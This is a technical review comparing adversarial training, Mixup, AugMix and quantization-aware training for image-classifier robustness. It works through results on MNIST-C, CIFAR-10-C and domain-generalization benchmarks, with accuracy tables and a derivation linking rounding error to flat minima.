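| Training | Mean | Wins, ties | Brightness | Impulse noise | Fog | Canny edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 86.9 → 75.6 | 2, 3 | 88 → 27 | 96 → 55 | 50 → 63 | 72 → 84 |
| Certified | 74.3 → 68.6 | 4, 2 | 34 → 11 | 91 → 65 | 23 → 25 | 63 → 68 |
| Adversarial, L2 limit | 89.8 → 87.0 | 7, 2 | 95 → 72 | 96 → 97 | 79 → 64 | 63 → 66 |
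| Gaussian noise | 86.9 → 92.4 | 12, 2 | 88 → 98 | 96 → 99 | 50 → 91 | 72 → 78 |

PGD training lowered overall accuracy by 11.3 points here, close to the 11.8 points for design A in Mu and Gilmer's comparison, so a difference in design does not explain the overall loss, but it does explain the result for fog. PGD training lowered accuracy on foggy digits from 92% to 65% in one paper and raised it from 50% to 63% in the other, because the PGD networks scored about the same in both papers while the standard networks scored very differently.

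The L2 network was more accurate on 7 corruptions and less accurate on 6, but its mean accuracy fell by 2.8 points because it dropped 23 points on brightness and 15 on fog.

### How thresholding makes a network fragile

Mu and Gilmer attribute the failure to a shortcut that MNIST images make possible. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white), and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can push only those 6% across 0.5, so a network that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at that threshold removes nearly all of the attack.

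This example uses five neighbouring pixels in a row that crosses a pen stroke two pixels wide. The hard threshold in the table turns values above 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0. The soft threshold subtracts 0.5 from each value and replaces negative results with 0.

| Image | Pixels | Hard threshold | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Attack of size 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0 |
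| Brightened by 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |

The hard threshold at 0.5 removes the attack completely, but it erases the digit from a brightened image because brightening lifts the background above 0.5. A person can still read the brightened digit because the stroke is lighter than its surroundings. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour can also find the stroke, since it gives 1 at the edge in the clean image, 0.4 at the edge in the brightened one, and 0 across the background in both.

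Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained network applied soft thresholds to the image. The layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so it rescaled the image and cut off everything below a certain value. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes many such one-weight filters in another adversarially trained network.

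With a soft threshold, the brightened digit does survive the first layer, as the table shows. But the background pixels, which gave 0 throughout training, now all give 0.1. Later layers were trained only on backgrounds of zeros and may well fail on this input, so the hard threshold is a simplification of what happens in the actual network.

There is good evidence that thresholding protects against attacks, though not all of it agrees. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) thresholded a network's input images and used no adversarial training. The network classified 64% of digits correctly under their strongest combination of attacks of size 0.3, compared with 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 0% for a standard one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that networks with built-in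 thresholds needed far fewer training examples to become robust. But when Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

Thresholding only partly explains the failures on MNIST-C. It best explains the failure on brightened digits, although the network with the certified design also fell to 34% on them after standard training. It explains the failure on impulse noise poorly. Schott and colleagues added black and white pixels at random until each network made an error. The median number of pixels was 44 for the standard network, 44 for the thresholded one and 13.5 for the adversarially trained one. Thresholding alone therefore did not make a network more sensitive to this noise. The second layer of Mądry and colleagues' network has a much wider range of weights than that of a standard network. This might give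 a single wrong pixel more influence, but that is a guess.

Running the thresholded network on MNIST-C would be a direct test. If the network failed on brightness and fog but stayed accurate on impulse noise, the two weaknesses would have different causes.

### Training on other corruptions

Adversarial training prepares a network for one narrow kind of disturbance, so a natural alternative is to train on many kinds. Mu and Gilmer trained their standard network further on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

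Among the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C, most of the improvement came from translation, where accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.4%. Across the other 14, average accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Fog improved from 91.7% to 96.6% and zigzag from 91.8% to 96.1%, but stripe fell from 91.5% to 75.4% and scaling from 96.0% to 85.4%. The network could learn every corruption directly, scoring above 98.5% on each when it trained on the same corruption used in the test. Thus, a network that tolerated 30 disturbances did not necessarily tolerate another.

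Rusak and colleagues' results show that tolerance to one corruption can carry over to others. Training on Gaussian noise alone improved accuracy on 12 of 15 corruptions, including several that look nothing like noise. The strength of the noise may be part of the reason. Its standard deviation was 0.5, so it would push a black pixel past 0.5 about 16% of the time. Thresholding single pixels would then cause frequent mistakes, and combining neighbouring pixels would work better.

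The gain is probably smaller in general than it looks here. Rusak and colleagues compared noise strengths by measuring accuracy on MNIST-C itself, and the noise-trained network started from an already trained one. About half of the 5.5-point gain came from fog, which the standard network of this design handled unusually badly. Mu and Gilmer's standard network averaged 90.7% on the same corruptions without noise training.

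### Possible reasons for QAT's better result

Hu and colleagues' study appears to be the only one to test QAT or Mixup on MNIST-C. *RECAP* (2026) also reports results on an "MNIST-C", but its test set uses a different list of corruptions, including snow and JPEG compression, and its baselines include neither method. Any explanation of why QAT won on 12 of 17 digit sets is conjecture, because none has been tested directly.

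The simplest explanation is that QAT may have done better than adversarial training because it leaves the training images unchanged, so nothing in the training favours the thresholds on single pixels that hurt adversarially trained models. This doesn't explain why QAT would beat standard training.

A second possibility is that rounding the weights acts like random noise and discourages overfitting. *QReg* (2022) traces this idea to earlier papers and notes that they assumed the effect without testing it. Digits may suit QAT because rounding reduces accuracy so little on them. In *Why Quantization Improves Generalization* (2022), networks with and without rounded weights performed about equally on clean MNIST, even though rounding left each weight only two possible values. A small network for colour photographs may need more precise weights, which would fit QAT's poor result on CIFAR-10.

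Rounding could also absorb disturbances in the input. *BiBench* (2023) offers this explanation for its finding that one-bit networks were about as robust to image corruptions as full-precision ones. Rounding is unlikely to do this at 8 bits, where the step on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.004, far too small to absorb a visible change in brightness. Hu and colleagues do not state the precision that QAT simulated during training.

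Results on ImageNet photographs are mixed. In *QGen* (2024), QAT reduced the gap between the loss on training images and on corrupted images for most of 15 corruptions. But a gap can shrink because the training loss rises, so this does not establish higher accuracy. In *RobustMQ* (2023), quantized networks were more vulnerable to corruptions than full-precision ones.

Mixup's 6 wins in 17 may have to do with the images it produces. Blending two digits gives grey strokes, but the background stays black wherever both originals are black. Training therefore includes many new shades of grey, but not the lighter background that brightness and fog produce.

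## Corrupted small photographs: Mixup and adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C

Adversarial training need not fail on photographs as it did on digits, because photographs have many intermediate pixel values, which make thresholding a poor shortcut. The usual test for small photographs is CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, along with a larger version for ImageNet. Several groups have tested Mixup or adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, so the evidence is better than for digits.

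### Corruptions and severity levels

Most papers use 15 of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the image (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects (lower contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). The other four are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Hu and colleagues used all 19.

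Each corruption comes at five severity levels, and the usual score is the mean over all 75 combinations of corruption and level. The accuracies below, in percent, are for an 18-layer residual network and come from *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021). The adversarial training limited perturbations to an L2 radius of 0.1.

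| Training | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| Adversarial | 93.6 | 91.1 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 83.4 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images but raised it by 3.5 points at corruption level 1 and 13.9 points at level 5. The measured benefit could therefore be small in a study of mild corruptions and large in a study of severe ones. Unfortunately, Hu and colleagues do not state which level they used.

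Papers also differ in which corruption levels they test. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only level 5, while *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out of its tests on the ImageNet version because the corruption often hides the object. For the standard network above, the score at level 5 and the mean score across all levels differ by almost 17 points.

### Average errors for four networks

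In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues compared Mixup and adversarial training with standard training on four network designs. Their main aim was to test their own method, also called AugMix, which averages a photograph with several altered copies of it, such as rotated or shifted versions. The label stays the same because every copy shows the same object, whereas Mixup blends two photographs and their labels. AugMix also adds a loss term that penalises different predictions for the original and its altered versions. The team excluded alterations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness.

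The table gives mean errors in percent, so lower is better. CIFAR-100-C applies the same corruptions to photographs in 100 classes.

| Test set and network | Standard | Mixup | Adversarial | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, AllConvNet | 30.8 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C, DenseNet | 30.7 | 24.6 | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet | 26.9 | 22.3 | 26.2 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNeXt | 27.5 | 22.6 | 27.0 | 10.9 |
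| CIFAR-10-C, mean | 29.0 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, AllConvNet | 56.4 | 53.4 | 56.0 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C, DenseNet | 59.3 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, Wide ResNet | 53.3 | 50.4 | 55.1 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt | 53.4 | 51.4 | 54.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, mean | 55.6 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 38.3 |

Mixup lowered the error of all four single networks on both datasets, by 4.6 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.0 to 3.9 on CIFAR-100-C. Adversarial training also lowered the error of all four on CIFAR-10-C, though two of them improved by less than a point. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered DenseNet's error by 4.1 points and AllConvNet's only slightly, and it raised the error of the other two.

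Little of Mixup's gain on corrupted images comes from higher in-distribution accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the mean error was 5.4% after standard training and 5.2% after Mixup. With Mixup, AllConvNet made slightly more errors on clean images (6.3% against 6.1%), but its error on corrupted images fell by 6.2 points. Adversarial training raised the clean error to 17.3% and lowered the error on corrupted images by only 1.8 points.

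The comparison with Mixup isn't quite even, though. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, was 0.0001 for Mixup and 0.0005 for all the other methods. Hendrycks and colleagues took these values from earlier papers on Mixup. Mixup may need less weight decay because it already restrains the network, or the lower value may account for some of the gain. A standard network trained with a weight decay of 0.0001 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

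These error rates are now mainly of historical interest. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2022, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is 92.78%, compared with 73.46% for a standard network. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), data augmentation (training on altered images) is still a dominant approach to handling corrupted images.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that training sets collected from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so these corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. They also found that scores on the ImageNet version of the benchmark have levelled off, and they built six deliberately artificial distortions as a replacement. A network trained only on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 has seen few pictures with blur, noise or heavy compression, so CIFAR-10-C still measures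 a shift for that network.

### Noise and blur against fog and contrast

Averages over 15 corruptions hide large differences between them. To explain these differences, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, split images into wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes across the image, such as the shift from sky to ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur. They subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies of the difference. Noise has a much larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and lower contrast mostly change the low ones.

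The table shows some of the reported accuracies, in percent, for a large wide residual network. For the last column, a low-pass filter removed fine detail from every image before the network classified it.

| Test set | Standard | Adversarial | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
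| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and 23 on glass blur, but lowered it by 17 on fog. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the network relying more on low frequencies after adversarial training, which makes it better at tolerating disturbances of fine detail but worse at tolerating broad ones.

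The filter tests this idea well because it forces a network to use low frequencies without any adversarial examples. The results follow much the same pattern, with gains on noise, blur and pixelation and losses on brightness, contrast and fog. The team also added noise of a fixed size in chosen frequency bands. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better.

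Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at level 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at level 5. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content.

The pattern may also not hold for other data. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, architecture and training method. On foggy digits, adversarial training hurt one network design and helped another.

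### How the perturbation radius changes the result

The adversarially trained network in the table above has the same clean accuracy as the one that Mądry and colleagues trained with a radius of 8 brightness levels out of 255, so it was probably trained with that radius too. A radius of 8 is far too large for corruptions. Kireev and colleagues got a mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C of 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% with a radius of 1, and 73.8% with a radius of 8. They attribute this to a loss of clean accuracy that grows with the radius and eventually outweighs the added tolerance.

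The choice of perturbation radius may explain some contradictory findings. Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on the ImageNet version of the benchmark, especially on fog and contrast, and noted that two earlier papers had reported benefits. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used published networks unchanged, and that the networks' makers had chosen the radii to defend against attacks.

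The same dependence appears with an L2 limit. The last row of the table shows on how many of the 15 corruptions adversarial training beat standard training. Accuracies are in percent.

| Corruption | Standard | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
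| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Mean of 15 | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Wins | – | 12 | 8 | 6 |

Adversarial training thus does better than standard training on most corruptions at some radii and worse on most of them at others. It loses accuracy on fog and contrast even at a radius of 0.01, the smallest the team tried.

Kireev and colleagues chose the radius that gave the best accuracy on the same 15 corruptions, which somewhat favours adversarial training. However, choosing it on the four spare corruptions gave the same radius on CIFAR-10. Luck in a single training run is also unlikely to explain a gain of 8 or 9 points, since the standard deviation of mean accuracy over three runs of a related method was 0.2 points. On a larger network, adversarial training with an L2 limit raised accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%.

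Surprisingly, even perturbations this small help. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.1/√3072, or about 0.0018, which is about half of one brightness level. Fog at level 3 produces an L2 change of about 7.2, some 70 times as large.

When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every training image, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%, compared with 83.4% for adversarial training. The network had adapted to that amount of noise, and its loss was higher on images with either less or more. Random noise vectors in 3,072 dimensions nearly all have the same length, here about 0.05 · √3072 ≈ 2.8, so the noisy training images lie in a thin shell around each original, whereas adversarial training searches the whole ball for the worst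 point. Leaving half of the training images clean largely fixed the problem and raised accuracy to 85.0%, but the test corruptions include Gaussian noise, so that figure overstates robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

The gain also shrinks on larger photographs. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the best L2 radius raised mean accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. An early version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that results on 32 × 32 pixel images do not predict results on larger ones.

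### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

AugMix roughly halved the error on CIFAR-10-C without using any of the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training images can still resemble the test corruptions when those exact corruptions are excluded. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph looks much like motion blur. In their experiments, training on such geometric changes improved accuracy on motion blur, but training on colour changes did not.

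To measure resemblance, they fed images to an already trained network and recorded how each alteration changed the values in its last hidden layer. The distance between a training method and a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average effect and the effect of the closest of 100,000 sampled altered images. They use the closest sample rather than the average because a few similar training examples can be enough to keep error on a corruption low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained that noise.

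Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple image alterations. The networks generally made fewer errors on a corruption when their training images were closer to the corrupted images. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but brightness was a clear exception.

They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in CIFAR-10-C but be about as difficult for a standard network, whose error was 27.0% on the old corruptions and 27.1% on the new ones. AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, and that of a method that adds noise to image patches rose from 17.0% to 23.8%. AugMix thus lost nearly a third of its advantage over the standard network but still made far fewer errors.

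That test included neither Mixup nor adversarial training. Adversarial training does best on fine-grained disturbances like its own, which fits the same reasoning. A light Mixup blend, say 90% of one photograph and 10% of another, lowers the contrast of the first and adds a faint haze, so Mixup might help with fog and contrast, where adversarial training is weakest, though this is a guess. Mintun and colleagues note that Mixup is harder to analyse in this way because it also changes the labels.

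### Mixup as a regulariser

Resemblance is one possible reason for Mixup's gains. Another is that Mixup acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training examples in needlessly complicated ways. Pinto and colleagues describe it as a case of vicinal risk minimisation, which replaces the loss at each training point by an average over its neighbourhood:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ L(θ, x̃, ỹ) ]

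Here (x̃, ỹ) is a random draw from the neighbourhood of example i, and E is the average over such draws. In training with Gaussian noise, the neighbourhood consists of noisy copies of the example with its original label. In Mixup, it consists of blends with other examples, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

Mixup therefore encourages a network's predicted probabilities to change nearly linearly between examples. It penalises a network that gives "cat" a probability close to 1 until halfway between a cat and a dog and then flips to "dog". Standard training uses no blended images, so it does nothing to discourage this abrupt change.

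Accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks highest, so making its predictions change more gradually helps only if this also moves the point where the top class changes. Suppose a standard network is shown a blend of a cat and a dog photograph, and switches to "dog" as soon as the blend is 20% dog. Mixup penalises this, since the label there is still 80% cat, and so pushes the switch towards the halfway point. Each training image can then be altered more before the prediction changes. However, this added tolerance is for changes in the direction of other photographs, and noise or blur seldom changes an image in that direction, so the benefit on CIFAR-10-C must come from some more general smoothing that Mixup does not directly require.

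Pinto and colleagues measured the benefit over five training runs with a large wide residual network. They also tested their own variant, RegMixup, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to the loss on the blended image. RegMixup worked best with much stronger blending than usual, at α = 10 or 20 instead of about 0.2.

In the table, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, so they are natural shifts. The first four columns are accuracies in percent, and the last two measure detection of unfamiliar inputs.

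| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 76.6 | 90.7 | 84.8 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| Mixup | 97.0 | 81.7 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 83.2 |
| RegMixup | 97.5 | 83.1 | 92.8 | 88.1 | 96.7 | 89.6 |
| AugMix | 96.4 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 85.9 | 91.3 | 89.8 |

Mixup improved accuracy on corrupted images by 5.1 points, close to the 4.6 points that Hendrycks and colleagues found with a smaller wide residual network. Its gains on the natural shifts were only 0.6 and 1.8 points. AugMix led RegMixup by 7 points on CIFAR-10-C but trailed it on both sets of new photographs. This is consistent with the idea that AugMix's lead comes partly from its training images resembling the synthetic corruptions.

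The last two columns cover a different task, which is to reject images that fit none of the classifier's classes. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles should give an uncertain prediction for a photograph of a house number, so that the system can ask for help. The score is the chance, in percent, that a random unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a random familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Mixup lowered this score from 96.0 to 87.5 for house numbers and from 88.6 to 83.2 for CIFAR-100 photographs.

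Pinto and colleagues attribute this drawback to the blended labels, which train the network to be unsure about everything and so make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. In RegMixup, the loss on clean images restores confidence where it is justified, and detection scores are slightly higher than with standard training. However, RegMixup training took about 1.5 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.2 times for Mixup.

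The *AugMix* paper independently found the same underconfidence. The gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy averaged 5.7% on clean images after standard training and 13.9% after Mixup. On corrupted images, where standard networks are far too confident, Mixup's lower confidence reduced the gap from 23.0% to 11.4%.

### Why averages and counts of wins disagree

Both methods lower the average error in most of these experiments, but Hu and colleagues found that adversarial training beat standard training on only 8 of 20 CIFAR-10 test sets, Mixup on 12, and QAT on 5. Both kinds of result can be true, because a count ignores the size of each gain. In this invented example, with errors in percent, a method has a lower error on two of five corruptions, the same share as 8 of 20.

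| Corruption | Standard error | Method's error | Change in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 25 | −25 | 0.50 |
| Glass blur | 40 | 30 | −10 | 0.75 |
| Contrast | 15 | 21 | +6 | 1.40 |
| Fog | 10 | 16 | +6 | 1.60 |
| Brightness | 6 | 11 | +5 | 1.83 |
| Mean | 24.2 | 20.6 | −3.6 | 1.22 |

The method lowers the average error by 3.6 points, although its error is higher than the standard network's on most corruptions. It is 22% worse by the measure in the last column, which divides its error by the standard network's on each corruption and then averages the results. Under this measure, an increase from 6% to 11% counts for more than a fall from 40% to 30%.

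Real results are similar. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training beat standard training on 8 of 15 corruptions and raised mean accuracy by 3.7 points, but the ratio of its error to standard training's averaged 1.08 across the corruptions, or 8% worse. In Kireev and colleagues' results, adversarial training at a radius of 0.5 also won on 8 of 15 and raised mean accuracy by 4.8 points. Linear interpolation between their figures for 0.5 and 1.0 gives 7 wins and a mean about 2 points above standard training at a radius of 0.75.

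Adversarial training could therefore have raised average accuracy despite winning only 8 of 20 comparisons, and so could Mixup, which won 12. Hu and colleagues' small ResNet-20 may still have gained less on average than the networks in the other experiments, or nothing. Someone choosing a method for an outdoor camera should look at the fog results separately, because a large gain on noise does not help in bad weather.

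No comparable average on CIFAR-10-C is available for QAT, so the 5 wins could in principle include large gains on noise. The nearest evidence, from RobustBench, suggests a loss instead. A heavily pruned network trained with AugMix scores 90.94%, while a version of the same design whose weights can take only two values scores 88.32%. Ensembles of such networks score 92.78% and 90.15%, respectively. In both pairs, two-valued weights go with about 2.6 points less accuracy on corrupted images, though they are a far coarser form of rounding than 8 bits.

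## Quantization-aware training on unseen visual domains: two studies that disagree

QAT beat standard training on only 5 of 20 CIFAR-10 test sets in Hu and colleagues' study. Other researchers have recommended QAT for domain generalization, a task that involves a larger kind of shift. The network trains on data from several known sources, or domains, and is tested on a domain it has never seen. For example, it might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches.

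Javed, Le and Salzmann (2025) found in *QT-DoG* that QAT raised accuracy on unseen domains, while Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that it lowered accuracy, often severely. Both teams used ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and learned step size quantization (LSQ), a form of QAT that adjusts the step size s along with the weights during training.

The two studies also had three datasets in common. PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). OfficeHome has 15,588 images of everyday objects in 65 classes and four domains, and DomainNet has 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains. The usual procedure is to train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, repeat this for each domain, and average the results.

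### Why rounding might favour flat minima

Earlier work links flat minima, where small weight changes barely raise the loss, to better accuracy on new data. Javed and colleagues argue that QAT steers training towards these minima because rounding keeps disturbing the weights. They treat the rounding error as random noise, expand the loss around the unrounded weights, and average the expansion over the noise to estimate the size of the effect.

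Let δ be the rounding error of one weight. On a grid with step s, it lies between −s/2 and s/2. If every value in that range is equally likely, δ has a mean of 0 and a variance of

(1/s) ∫ x² dx = s²/12, with x running from −s/2 to s/2.

Now let δ stand for the errors of all the weights together. To second order, the loss of the rounded network is

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The gradient term averages to 0 because the errors do. If the errors of different weights are independent, their products also average to 0, which leaves only the diagonal entries of H. Each of these contributes half its value times s²/12, so the expected loss is

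E[L(w + δ)] ≈ L(w) + (s²/24) · tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries of H and measures total curvature. QAT should therefore act like standard training with a penalty on sharp minima. With b bits, a grid over a fixed range has 2ᵇ values, so removing one bit roughly doubles the step size s and quadruples the penalty. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the penalty by about 256.

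In this invented example, a sharp minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a trace of 1,000, and a flat one has a loss of 0.12 and a trace of 100. The table gives the expected loss after rounding.

| Step size | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| 0.02 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 0.04 | 0.167 | 0.127 |
| 0.08 | 0.367 | 0.147 |

With fine rounding, the sharp minimum still has the lower loss. At a step of 0.04, the flat minimum has the lower loss, but by 0.08 its loss has also risen noticeably. If this argument is right, an intermediate number of bits should work best.

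The derivation assumes that the errors are small enough for a second-order expansion, evenly spread, and independent of one another and of the gradient. Javed and colleagues checked the spread in several layers of a ResNet-50 and found it very close to uniform; the layer they describe in detail used 7 bits. An even spread would be a poor approximation with 2 or 3 bits, or with many clipped weights. LSQ can also shrink the penalty by learning a smaller step, though this increases clipping. The penalty concerns the loss on the training domains, so connecting it with accuracy on a new domain requires a further assumption.

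The weakest assumption is that rounding error is random. A stored weight rounds to the same value every time until training moves it past the midpoint between two quantization levels. Other weights can adapt to this constant error, but not to noise that changes at every step.

An experiment by Javed and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They added truly random uniform noise to the weights while training on PACS. Noise of up to 0.000005 in either direction raised OOD accuracy from 84.7% to 85.6%, but noise of up to 0.0001 lowered it to 82.9%. Rounding to 7 bits gave 87.8%. If the weights in a channel range from −0.1 to 0.1, 7-bit rounding causes errors of up to about 0.0008, eight times the largest noise they tried. According to the derivation, rounding should then have done more harm than the random noise, so the curvature penalty can't be the whole reason for QAT's gain.

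### Gains with 7-bit weights

In their main experiment, Javed and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, for 5,000 steps, or 15,000 on DomainNet. They began rounding the weights at step 2,000, or 8,000 on DomainNet, and left the last layer unrounded. They chose among the saved versions of a network by comparing their accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

The table gives OOD accuracy in percent, with Mixup's results from the same comparison. VLCS has 10,729 images in five classes, and its four domains differ less. The last row also includes Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs on which QAT raised accuracy too.

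| Dataset | Standard | QAT, 7 bits | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.7 | 87.8 | 84.3 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 45.1 | 39.6 |
| Mean of five datasets | 63.8 | 66.2 | 63.9 |

QAT gave higher accuracy than standard training on every dataset. The five figures for standard training average 63.4, so the mean gain is about 2.8 points rather than 2.4. With three runs per result, the gains on PACS and DomainNet are four to five times their standard errors, and the gains on VLCS and OfficeHome are about twice theirs. Mixup made little difference on average, although it did as well as QAT on OfficeHome.

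Most of the gain on PACS came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.3%. Accuracy on cartoons rose from 79.7% to 82.4%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed and accuracy on art paintings fell from 89.8% to 89.1%. Sketches have no colour and little texture, so a network that relies on either does badly on them. The result is good evidence that quantization-aware training helps on sketches, but much weaker evidence that it helps on unseen domains in general.

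A method that rounds the network to 7 bits after training gave 83.7% on PACS, a point below the unrounded network, whereas two QAT methods gave 87.4% and 87.8%. The benefit must therefore come from training with the rounding in place. Methods without rounding can also provide a benefit: SWAD, which averages the weights from many points late in training, reached a mean of 66.9% on the five datasets.

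The number of bits mattered a good deal, as the derivation predicts. These are the OOD accuracies on PACS, in percent:

| Bits | 32 (unrounded) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.7 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

The peak at 7 bits is suspiciously narrow. Nearly all of the gain disappears at 8 bits, where only 0.3 points remain, although a chart in the same paper shows a gain of 2.0 points there. Accuracy was similarly sensitive to other settings. It fell to 85.1% when rounding started at step 4,000 instead of 2,000, and to 86.3% when each layer used a single step size instead of one per channel.

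Javed and colleagues made these comparisons on the test domains, so their best PACS result probably overstates what a developer could expect without data from those domains. They acknowledge that 7 bits may not be the best choice elsewhere and suggest using a few images from the new domain to choose the bit-width. Overstatement is less of a concern for DomainNet, where they report no search over bit-widths and the gain was even larger.

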